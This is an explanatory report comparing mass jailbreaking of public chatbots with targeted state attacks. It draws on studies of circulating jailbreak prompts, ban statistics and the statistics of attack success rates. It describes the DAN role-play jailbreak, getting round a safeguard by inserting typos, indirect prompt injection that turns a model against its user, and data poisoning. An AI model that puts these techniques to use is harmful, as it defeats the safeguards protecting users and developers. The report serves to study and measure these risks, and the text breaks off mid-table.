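# Mass jailbreaking of public chatbots compared with targeted attacks by states

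## Two kinds of attack and three ways to count them

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and write replies to what a user types. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer them to the public as chatbots, and armed forces use them too. The law professor Scott Sullivan reports in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026) that the Pentagon signed separate contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic in mid-2025. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as help with weapons or malicious software, but many people try to get that help anyway. Others try to mislead or sabotage models that someone else relies on.

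These attackers differ widely in skill and means. At one end, a user copies a prompt from a forum and pastes it into a chatbot with a question. This takes a minute and requires no understanding of why the prompt works. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, analysed 1,405 such prompts found in circulation. At the other end, a team working for a government spends weeks on one target, with ample money, specialists and accounts. A state-linked operator is a person or group that investigators attribute to a government, with a stated degree of confidence.

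Novices can be patient too, so patience alone does not distinguish the two kinds of attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend, yet the novices in its model work for more than two weeks on a serious plan to cause harm. From here on, an attempt is one input, or one connected series of inputs, meant to cause a failure. A failure occurs when the model gives the forbidden help, or takes the forbidden action, well enough to serve the attacker. Much of the difficulty in comparing the two kinds of attack arises because the forum user's single paste and the state team's six weeks of work can each count as one attempt under these definitions.

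### How safeguards stack up

A request to a well-guarded chatbot has to pass several checks. Clymer and colleagues describe them for a hypothetical developer, choosing measures they expect leading companies to use. An identity check at sign-up makes it hard for a banned user to open a new account. An input classifier then screens each request. This is a safeguard classifier, a separate model that blocks forbidden inputs or outputs. If the request gets through, the chatbot itself may decline because of refusal training, in which the developer trains it on a set of written rules. If the chatbot answers, an output classifier reads the request and the answer together and can withhold the answer.

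Each block also leaves a record. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests faces a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban. In the worst cases, staff review the log and report the user to the authorities. The developer also collects working attacks from its logs, the internet and a bounty scheme, and updates the chatbot and the classifiers every 24 hours.

These layers affect the two attackers differently. Developers can read prompts posted on a public forum, so those prompts tend to stop working as developers patch against them. A state team that keeps its method secret avoids some of that patching, but it has to keep its accounts from being shut down while it sends a long series of suspicious-looking requests. Real deployments also differ a good deal. The speaker in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* reported that a team of testers needed about 30 minutes to get past the safeguards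 of some providers' latest models and about five hours for others. Attackers who have a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can remove the safeguards altogether.

### What the attacker is after

A jailbreak is input written by the user to make a model do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Most jailbreaks work for only some requests. Attackers most want a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole class of forbidden requests. Clymer and colleagues define the term more strictly, also requiring the answers to be as good as those that unrestricted access would give.

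In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or document, to turn the model against the user. SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, describes a harmless demonstration in which researchers used this method to make Bing's chatbot deny that Albert Einstein had won the Nobel Prize. An attacker could use the same method to instruct a model to forward a user's files.

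In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, planting material in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) considers such attacks hard to mount in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, but it lists three documented cases. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. On the malware-checking service VirusTotal, someone submitted near-copies of a family of ransomware until the system misclassified it. All three systems kept learning from outside input after release, so the same approach would not work on a model that its developer trains once on checked data.

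In a distillation attack, the attacker targets the model itself, querying it on a mass scale in violation of its terms and training another model on the answers. NIST covers a related attack, model extraction, and cites research showing that an exact copy is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent one is, in general, computationally prohibitive. An attacker using distillation can settle for a model that performs nearly as well on the tasks that matter. Each query may look harmless on its own, so a safeguard that judges one request at a time is unlikely to detect the attack.

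### The model as tool and the model as victim

News of governments "attacking AI" mixes two situations. In the first, the attacker uses the model as a tool. An operator who wants a public chatbot to write phishing emails has to defeat its safeguards first, and the harm falls later on whoever opens the emails. In the second, the model belongs to the victim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) gives the example of a military decision aid that receives deceptive data from an adversary. The adversary may never prompt the model, and refusal training doesn't help because the attack relies on the model doing its ordinary job with false inputs.

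Standards bodies distinguish between the two kinds of attack. NIST treats misuse as a separate class of attack that applies only to models that generate content. The OECD summarises the other goals in NIST's taxonomy as violations of a system's availability, integrity or privacy. In those attacks, the victim is the system's owner.

The distinction determines how an attempt is counted. Suppose a state-linked operator jailbreaks a public chatbot to prepare a break-in at another country's defence ministry. The purpose and final target are military, but the operator is attacking a civilian product's safeguards. The attempt therefore counts as an attack on the public chatbot. It is not evidence of how often anyone attacks the ministry's own language model, if it has one.

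### Attempts, expected failures, expected harm

Adversarial pressure is the total hostile effort that a deployment meets. It has at least three reasonable measures:

- the number of attempts, N;
- expected failures, the sum of n × p over all types of attack, where n is the number of attempts of one type and p is their chance of success;
- expected harm, the sum of n × p × h, where h is the harm that one success of that type does.

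The invented figures below describe a public chatbot and a language model that helps a military supply office. For simplicity, each faces only one type of attack.

| Deployment | Attempts (N) | Chance of success (p) | Expected failures | Harm per success (h) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Military supply assistant | 400 | 5% | 20 | 2 | 40 |

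The public chatbot is under more pressure when measured by attempts or expected harm, and the military assistant is under more pressure when measured by expected failures. The expected-harm comparison assumes that a wrong stock figure does less damage than, say, usable advice on making a weapon. If the military assistant helped to choose targets and h rose from 2 to 50, its expected harm would be 1,000.

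The sums run over types of attack because an average hides rare, skilled attacks. Adding ten expert attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, to the public chatbot's million increases N by only 0.001% but raises expected failures from 10 to 15.

Clymer and colleagues build their estimate of risk in the same way, with more care about time. They multiply the expected number of attempts in a year by the damage per success and by the chance of success, and they let that chance grow with the time t that an attacker invests:

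risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts, D is the damage per success, and f(t) describes how attempts are spread over different amounts of time. Safeguards are modeled as delay. Suppose a novice needs answers to fifty dangerous requests and can use five a day. Without safeguards, this takes ten days. If getting past the safeguards fifty times takes another twenty days, the novice has the same chance of success on day thirty as they would have had on day ten without safeguards, and some novices will have given up by then. To find how much risk the chatbot adds, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without it.

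This model covers only novices, so it excludes government teams with larger budgets. It also assumes that attempts are independent, which stops being true once a universal jailbreak is shared, because p then rises for everyone who hears of it. Clymer and colleagues simulated that case with illustrative settings, and risk crossed the developer's limit three months after the jailbreak appeared. They warn that releasing a chatbot makes such a discovery more likely because many more people start looking for jailbreaks, and those who find one need not be the people who use it to cause harm.

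### When has a jailbreak succeeded?

Estimates of p come mostly from red teaming, authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. Testers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under stated definitions of "attempt" and "success". These definitions can change the result more than the choice of attack does. Some researchers count any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. Others use a second model to check whether the answer is harmful, or whether it breaks the developer's policy.

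Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, use a stricter test, which requires an answer to carry out the malicious intent and be complete. They applied eleven jailbreak methods to sixty forbidden questions, sent the resulting 660 prompts to GPT-4o mini, discarded the answers with refusal phrases, and labelled 330 of the remaining answers by hand. Their published scores imply that only 73 of those 330 answers (22%) met the test. The others were off-topic, vague or incomplete. Many of these failures occurred because the jailbreak disguised or broke up the question so thoroughly that the model answered a different one.

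The team then ran eight existing methods of judging on the same answers, and these agreed with the human labels between 29% and 81% of the time. Even the highest score is only slightly better than the 78% that a judge would get by calling every answer unsuccessful, which one of the eight appears to have done. The method from the JailbreakRadar benchmark erred the other way, and its scores imply that it judged about 305 answers successful, four times the true number. JailMeter, which uses several cooperating model-based judges to reduce an answer to the parts relevant to the question before ruling on it, agreed with the labels 97% of the time.

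That last figure measures agreement with the team's own criterion, on answers from a single model. Three annotators did apply the criterion consistently to a sample of 100 answers, with an agreement score of 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They judged whether an answer was complete and specific, not whether its instructions would work. Even so, two judges of identical text differed fourfold, so a published success rate is of little use for estimating expected failures unless readers know what it counted as a success. The stricter test also changes which models look safe. Huang and colleagues found that jailbreaks sometimes succeeded less often on small models than on large ones, because the small models could not follow a complicated jailbreak well enough to produce anything useful.

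### Is the military setting uniquely hostile?

Several writers argue that military AI faces a kind of opposition that civilian systems do not. The philosopher David Danks wrote in IEEE Spectrum that deliberate attacks might be rare in everyday life because they take so much effort to construct, but that defence systems will invariably meet opponents with the time, energy and ability to construct them, often on ground that the opponent controls. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, lists possible attacks in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026): poisoned training data, hidden backdoors, prompt injection, and false data that an enemy leaves in the environment without touching the system. The white paper *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) argues that test results from benign conditions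 may not hold once an adversary tries to break a component.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) also think that civilian knowledge often fails to carry over to military use. Their example, a surgical robot in a field hospital with weak and intermittent communications, involves a harsh environment rather than a hostile one.

The other side is more a body of evidence than a school of thought. Shen and colleagues documented jailbreak prompts in public circulation, and every real poisoning case in NIST's list involves a civilian service. Neither source compares its findings with military systems, but both undermine the premise that attacks in everyday life are rare. Danks had in mind image classifiers, where an attacker must calculate a change to the pixels or carefully place tape on a road sign. A chatbot user can simply copy and paste a jailbreak that somebody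 else has written, and the volume of hostile prompts that public chatbots receive reflects that.

The writers on defence are discussing skill (p) and stakes (h), while the record of public attacks concerns the number of attempts (n). For a military model, n depends partly on its owners' choices. *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (2018), Peter Eckersley's white paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, advised armed forces to avoid machine learning exposed to direct or foreseeable indirect input from adversaries. A force that took this advice would still have dangerous enemies, but they would make few attempts on its models.

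Sullivan, who teaches at West Point, accepts that military AI is a special case but gives different reasons: the rewards for moving fast, harm that falls on others, and secrecy. When a civilian chatbot invents a legal citation, a judge notices, but classification hides comparable military failures. It would also hide attacks, so the lack of military cases in public lists like NIST's is weak evidence that few have happened.

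## How much hostile prompting public chatbots receive

Attacks on public chatbots are better documented than attacks on military models, partly because many attackers post their prompts for others to use. In the first systematic study of these prompts, Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. The models they tested are long out of date, but the study still documents how jailbreaks spread and how long they lasted.

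### Jailbreaks in circulation, 2022 to 2023

The team drew on fourteen sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three websites where people publish prompts, and two existing datasets. They relied mostly on users' own labels to find candidate jailbreaks, including Reddit posts tagged "Jailbreak" and everything on a forum devoted to jailbreaking. As a check, three people labelled a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and they agreed with one another almost perfectly.

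Jailbreaks made up 9.3% of the collection, but that figure depends on where the team looked for prompts. The team took only posts tagged as jailbreaks from r/ChatGPT, the largest of the forums, so all 176 prompts from it were jailbreaks. The collection also doesn't show how often other people pasted each prompt into a chatbot.

Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families of similar texts, which they called "communities". They measured the similarity of two prompts by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, linked prompts that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to find clusters of linked prompts. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, each of these small families came from two accounts and circulated for 42 days. The eleven larger families averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Prompts in the earliest and most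 widespread of these larger families asked ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "do anything now", a character who ignores its developer's rules.

Most contributors were amateurs, and 632 of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once. But 28 accounts kept revising and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The busiest posted 36 over 250 days, moving on from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those models appeared. Shen and colleagues could not tell who ran these accounts.

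Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-sharing websites 23 days later on average. From September 2023, the websites supplied more than three-quarters of the jailbreaks in the collection. Discord users sharing one family of jailbreaks asked others to keep it off public platforms to avoid detection, and it took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit.

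The team tested how long jailbreaks kept working across three versions of GPT-3.5. They took five prompts from each of the eleven large families, paired each prompt with 390 forbidden questions, and ran every pair five times. They counted a success when the model answered the question.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average of 55 jailbreaks | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
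| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

Five of the jailbreaks succeeded more than 95% of the time on both the March version and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. The June version was almost as vulnerable as the March one, so publication did not lead to a quick fix. The November version stopped most of the jailbreaks. It also refused to add 1 and 1 when the question came with one of the blocked prompts, so Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard aimed at jailbreak prompts themselves.

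Adding random typing errors to 10% of the words got round that safeguard, raising the best jailbreak's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. The team also tested 129 jailbreaks from the smaller families. Three still worked more than 80% of the time on the November version, so less popular jailbreaks could outlast the famous ones.

### Two million recorded conversations

Shared prompts show what attackers pass around. To find out what people actually type, researchers need recorded conversations. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, pooled 2,224,629 of them from six public datasets:

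| Dataset | Conversations | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | general users |
| WildChat | 990,372 | general users |
| ShareGPT | 90,665 | users who chose to publish their chats |
| GRT2 | 72,050 | participants at the hacker conference DEF CON 32 |
| OASST2 | 65,143 | general users |
| GRT1 | 6,399 | participants at DEF CON 31 |

The study classified conversations by automatic toxicity scores, which run from 0 to 1. A conversation counted as an unsuccessful jailbreak if only the user's side scored above 0.5, as a successful one if both sides did, and as normal otherwise. By this measure, there were 73,941 unsuccessful and 36,288 successful jailbreaks, together 5.0% of the pool.

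That 5% is the closest available estimate of the share of traffic that is hostile, but it measures toxic language, not attempts to get past a refusal. Creo and colleagues deliberately ignored intent because it is hard to judge from a transcript. Their rule therefore counts swearing at a chatbot over a broken spreadsheet as a jailbreak attempt, but misses a user who politely talks the chatbot into explaining how to make a poison. The 5% is also an average across very different groups of users.

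They mainly asked whether jailbreaks are more complex than ordinary conversations. They took up to 10,000 conversations of each type from each dataset, 103,981 in all, and measured the users' messages in about a dozen ways. Simple measures included length, readability and variety of vocabulary. Others measured how far a text shrinks when compressed, how closely its word frequencies follow the usual pattern of the language, how well one turn follows from another, and how many people and things a reader has to keep in mind. They also used a small language model, Gemma-3-1B, to measure how predictable the text was.

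With so many messages, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so Creo and colleagues relied on a measure of effect size called Cliff's delta:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

Here X is the score of a random item from one group and Y the score of a random item from the other. A δ of 0 means neither group tends to score higher, and a δ of 1 means every X exceeds every Y. The team treated values between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible. Across 36 comparisons the mean was 0.016, and only three fell outside that range, all comparing successful jailbreaks with normal conversations. Successful jailbreaks were somewhat longer (δ = 0.20), had a less varied vocabulary (−0.18), and compressed slightly better (−0.16). Ignoring ties, a δ of 0.20 means a random successful jailbreak is longer than a random normal conversation 60% of the time.

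In WildChat, the only large dataset with dates over a long period, the toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed roughly level. The toxicity of the chatbot's replies fell in June 2023 and stayed lower for most of the period, which Creo and colleagues attribute to updates of the underlying models. They conclude that the complexity of ordinary users' jailbreaks has a practical limit and that there is no escalating arms race.

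The evidence shows only that people who write toxic messages to chatbots do not write unusually elaborate ones, even at a hacker conference. Complex wording is a poor guide to skill, because anyone can paste a long, intricate jailbreak, and a short one may have taken weeks of testing. A skilled attacker may also try to make each message look ordinary, and the toxicity rule would then place the whole conversation in the normal group. The study therefore cannot show how skilled the best attackers are. Creo and colleagues warn that researchers could develop more sophisticated jailbreaks for laypeople to copy.

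### Flagged content and banned accounts

Developers see all of their own traffic, and some publish enforcement figures. Anthropic reports that it banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, January 2026). It reports banning 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), about 63,000 a day and nearly eight times the total for the previous six months.

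Anthropic also bans accounts for breaching its terms of service or for use from countries it does not support. The total does not separate those bans from cases such as cyber misuse, so it does not show an eightfold rise in attacks. The same grounds applied to the count for late 2025, so they do not explain the jump by themselves. More users, better detection or a wave of automated sign-ups could each have contributed. Some bans were also wrong. Users appealed against 398,000 of them, and Anthropic reversed 42,000.

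The number of bans also differs from the number of attempts. A banned user may have sent hundreds of hostile prompts, or none if the ban was for signing up from a country where the service isn't allowed. The bans show that enforcement against misuse of a public chatbot affects millions of accounts a year, but they can't be used to calculate the share of prompts that are hostile.

Counts of flagged content are narrower still. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child-exploitation cases in the first half of 2026. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the same period, and 12,614 of them came from matching files against known abuse images. A person can upload such an image without trying to get past the model's refusals. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes a wider set of tools, including classifiers, reasoning models, lists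 of blocked terms and reports from users. A count of everything those tools flagged would measure hostile prompting better, but it would still depend on how strictly OpenAI set them.

### How many people use chatbots, and how much

The last figure needed for an estimate is total use. The latest count for ChatGPT is more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a December 2026 Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The Polish broadcaster TVN24, in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, gives a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app and more than a billion for Meta AI. Monthly counts include people who use a service only once in the month, so they are not comparable with ChatGPT's weekly count.

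The figure for daily prompts is older, from mid-2025. Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count* reports more than 2.5 billion a day, up from 1 billion in December 2024. ChatGPT had just over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, so there were about 3.6 prompts a day per weekly user. The ratio was about 3.3 in December 2024, when IT之家 puts weekly users at 300 million, so use per person changed fairly little while the number of weekly users more than doubled.

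If the mid-2025 ratio of prompts to weekly users still holds, 1.2 billion weekly users send about 4.3 billion prompts a day. The true figure could be higher. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, though a steady supply of new users lowers the average.

OpenAI's comparison with Google offers a rough check on ChatGPT's daily total from mid-2025. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT handles one search-like query for every five on Google. TechRound, a technology news site, puts Google at about 5 trillion searches a year, or 13.7 billion a day. A fifth of that is 2.7 billion, which is more than ChatGPT's entire mid-2025 daily total. OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, so the check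 confirms only that the old total is probably too low.

### Estimating hostile prompts a day

The calculation itself is simple:

hostile prompts a day = daily prompts × share that are hostile

| Share hostile | At 2.5 billion prompts a day (mid-2025) | At 4.3 billion a day (scaled to 1.2 billion users) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 250,000 | 430,000 |
| 0.1% | 2.5 million | 4.3 million |
| 1% | 25 million | 43 million |

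These shares are assumptions, and the hundredfold gap between the top and bottom rows adds far more uncertainty than the estimate of total use does. The 5% from Creo and colleagues would give 215 million hostile messages a day, but only if every rude conversation counted as an attack and every message in it as hostile. A few million a day is a reasonable working figure for ChatGPT alone. It could easily be too high or too low by a factor of ten, and the main sources of error do not all bias it in the same direction.

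Any count based on suspicious content overstates hostile use because it includes curious and careless users, who swear at chatbots, write violent fiction or test the limits to see what happens. A developer's list of forbidden topics is also a poor guide to hostility, because it can cover ordinary questions, such as one about a tenancy dispute. Shen and colleagues built their questions from OpenAI's 2023 rules, which restricted some legal, financial and health advice. The March version of GPT-3.5 answered 78% of the legal questions without a jailbreak.

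The rarity of real attacks makes this problem worse. If 0.01% of 4.3 billion prompts are hostile, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless prompts would produce 387,000 correct flags and about 4.3 million wrong ones. Only about one flag in twelve would be correct. A developer that published the number of flags as a count of attacks would overstate the number it had caught by a factor of about twelve.

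Filters also miss successful attacks, which lowers the developer's count. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, only 0.01% of the replies to jailbreaks in the DAN family were toxic, because the model gave forbidden answers in polite language. A toxicity filter like the one Creo and colleagues used would have missed nearly all of those successes. Filters designed to enforce a developer's rules did little better. OpenAI's moderation tool cut the average success rate of the jailbreaks from 68.5% to 59.4%, catching roughly one success in eight, though it caught about 43% of successes by the single most effective jailbreak. These figures are from 2023, and current safeguard classifiers may perform quite differently.

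Open datasets add a further distortion because their users differ from ChatGPT's. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where visitors test and compare models, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to let researchers keep their conversations. People testing a model probably push its limits more often than people using one at work. But anyone planning a serious crime has good reason to avoid a service that openly records conversations for research. The datasets may therefore contain too much casual provocation and too little determined misuse.

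There are fewer attempts than hostile prompts, because attackers often try several versions of a prompt in one attempt. After a jailbreak was blocked, Shen and colleagues typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat its earlier success rate, and about one to three for the most effective jailbreak. If the average attempt took five prompts, 4.3 million hostile prompts would amount to 860,000 attempts.

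Many of those attempts would also be copies. The 1,405 jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found in circulation fall into 131 families, so there are roughly ten times as many published prompts as distinct approaches, even before counting reuse. If ten thousand people use the same jailbreak, a developer's servers have to process ten thousand attempts. But those attempts tend to succeed or fail together, so they test the safeguards far less thoroughly than ten thousand different jailbreaks would.

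## How many weak attempts add up to a failure

A public chatbot that receives close to a million attempts a day could fail daily even if nearly every attempt is hopeless. To calculate how often, suppose that each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on any other. The chatbot withstands one attempt with probability 1 − p. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so it withstands N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one failure is what remains:

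P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The expected number of failures is Np. This comes to one failure for a million attempts that each have a one-in-a-million chance of success, and also for twenty expert campaigns that each have a 5% chance. The rest of the distribution is almost the same too:

| | Weak attempts | Expert campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Number (N) | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Chance of success (p) | 0.0001% | 5% |
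| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failure | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| Chance of exactly one | 36.8% | 37.7% |
| Chance of two or more | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| Chance of at least one | 63.2% | 64.2% |

The success rates are hypothetical and were chosen so that the totals match. At these rates, one expert campaign is equivalent to 50,000 weak attempts. Reaching a 95% chance of at least one failure would take about three million weak attempts or 59 expert campaigns.

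A chatbot that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, would average one harmful answer a day, but more than a third of days would pass without any. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) also uses this example. It approximates the chance of at least one harmful answer in a day as Np, the number of queries times the chance per query, which is 1. Np is the expected number of harmful answers, and it is close to the chance of at least one only when it is well below 1.

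The chance of at least one failure is the better guide when one answer is enough to do the harm because its recipient can pass it on to anyone. For harms such as fraudulent emails, where each failure does separate damage, the expected number of failures is more useful.

The formula also limits what a developer can conclude from a test with no failures. A model with a p of three in a million would have a 5% chance of passing a million test attempts, so a pass does not rule out that rate. At 860,000 attempts a day, the illustrative figure for ChatGPT in the previous section, that rate would mean two or three failures a day.

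### When the attempts are copies

Copied attempts are not independent. Suppose that the million attempts consist of 1,000 distinct prompts, each pasted 1,000 times. Each prompt either always works or never does, with a one-in-a-million chance that it works. All the copies of a prompt then share one outcome, so there are only 1,000 independent chances:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000 ≈ 0.1%

The number of copies doesn't affect the chance, which would stay at 0.1% even if people pasted each prompt another thousand times. Adding a thousand new prompts would double it.

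The expected number of failures is still one, but in 999 cases out of 1,000 nothing gets through, and in the remaining case one prompt typically works all 1,000 times. Whether anyone gets past the safeguards therefore depends on how varied the attempts are. Once someone has, the number of failures depends on how many times the working prompt is used.

Real prompts fall between all-or-nothing and fully independent. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, and several research groups have found that asking repeatedly makes a forbidden answer more likely. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 forbidden questions and found that a rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They tested fairly small models, but the result suggests that people who rephrase a prompt in their own words add more variety than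 people who paste it unchanged.

Later attempts can also add fewer successes than earlier ones. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one type of attack that revises its prompt in steps succeeded 477 times against Claude Fable 5, and 247 of those successes came at the first step. The number would fall even if the steps were independent, because fewer unanswered requests remain after each one. But the study also describes the models' deeper refusals as stable, which suggests that some requests are much harder than others. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) warns that the formula for independent attempts may not fit requests of unequal difficulty or attacks that adapt between attempts.

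### What an average success rate hides

Suppose that 999 of 1,000 circulating prompts never work and the other works half the time. The average success rate is 0.05%, but no prompt has that rate. If people try each prompt once, there is a 50% chance that one works. Anyone who copies the working prompt will succeed at a thousand times the average rate.

Published tests often have the opposite fault, because they report an attack only at its best setting. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should publish the whole distribution. They ran two attacks on small open-weight models in every combination of a few settings, nine for an attack that rewrites prompts and 36 for one that encodes them, using 100 forbidden requests. Besides the average and the best success rate, they counted the requests that at least one setting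 got answered:

| Attack and target model | Average setting | Best setting | At least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| Rewriting, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Encoding, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Encoding, Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Encoding, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The encoding attack on Mistral-7B performs five times as well at its best setting as it typically does, but an attacker who tried every setting could do even better.

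In the same data, varying an attack helped, but the variations did not always behave like independent attempts. After one round against Mistral-7B, the three versions of the rewriting attack succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests. At least one version succeeded on 48%, close to the 49% expected if their successes were independent. The 36 settings of the encoding attack overlapped much more and achieved much less than 36 unrelated attacks would have. Against Llama-3.1-8B, at least one setting succeeded on 43% of requests, whereas independence would imply at least 62%.

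Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn differences between requests into a formula. They assume that the chance of success per try varies from one forbidden request to another according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. After N tries at each request, the share with at least one success is approximately:

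1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. When α is small, many requests have almost no chance of success, so further tries raise the success rate slowly. If every request has exactly a 1% chance per try, 1,000 tries at each will succeed on practically all of them. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average chance is still 1%, but 1,000 tries at each will succeed on only about 37% of requests.

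Single-try success rates can therefore rank attacks wrongly. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1 mini succeeded less often than another on the first try but more often by the fifteenth. Using 100 tries per request, they forecast the success rate after 1,000 with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law in the number of tries. If the paper is right, forecasts of this form will become less accurate as the number of tries grows.

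Comparisons are also unreliable when attacks get different numbers of tries. Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack led another by 32 percentage points. When the researchers changed how many answers each attack could produce and how one of them searched, the first attack trailed by 50 points. They add that choosing among many answers can magnify a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes, it would record a false success for 63% of requests after 100 answers to each.

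### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Developers can't run billions of test queries before a release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a few hundred queries to try to predict failures at a much larger scale. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will respond to it with the behaviour in question, such as a forbidden answer. Even when a test produces only refusals, these probabilities show how close the model came to answering.

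They forecast three kinds of risk for a deployment that receives n queries:

- the highest elicitation probability among them, which belongs to the most effective query;
- the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%;
- the chance of at least one forbidden answer if the model answers each query once.

If n queries are independent and each has its own probability of success, p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

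The main experiment covered ten questions about dangerous chemicals and nine about biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit the answer. The team removed queries that already contained a key term from the answer, then calculated how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models were to reply with one particular harmful sentence. This calculation takes little compute because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, but it misses other ways of saying the same thing.

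To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the worst flood in a century. It gives reasons to expect that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line. If S(ψ) is that share, then:

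log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The team fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the score that one query in n should exceed:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Converting that score back into a probability gives the forecast. The invented example below uses two measured points instead of ten:

| How rare the query is | Chance of a forbidden answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
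| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

A developer that tested only 1,000 queries would probably see only refusals here. Among a million queries, the most effective query would have about a 6.5% chance of working each time someone sent it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method by forecasting from 100 to 1,000 queries to larger sets that they had also measured. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

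| Forecast | Average error, top ten scores | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
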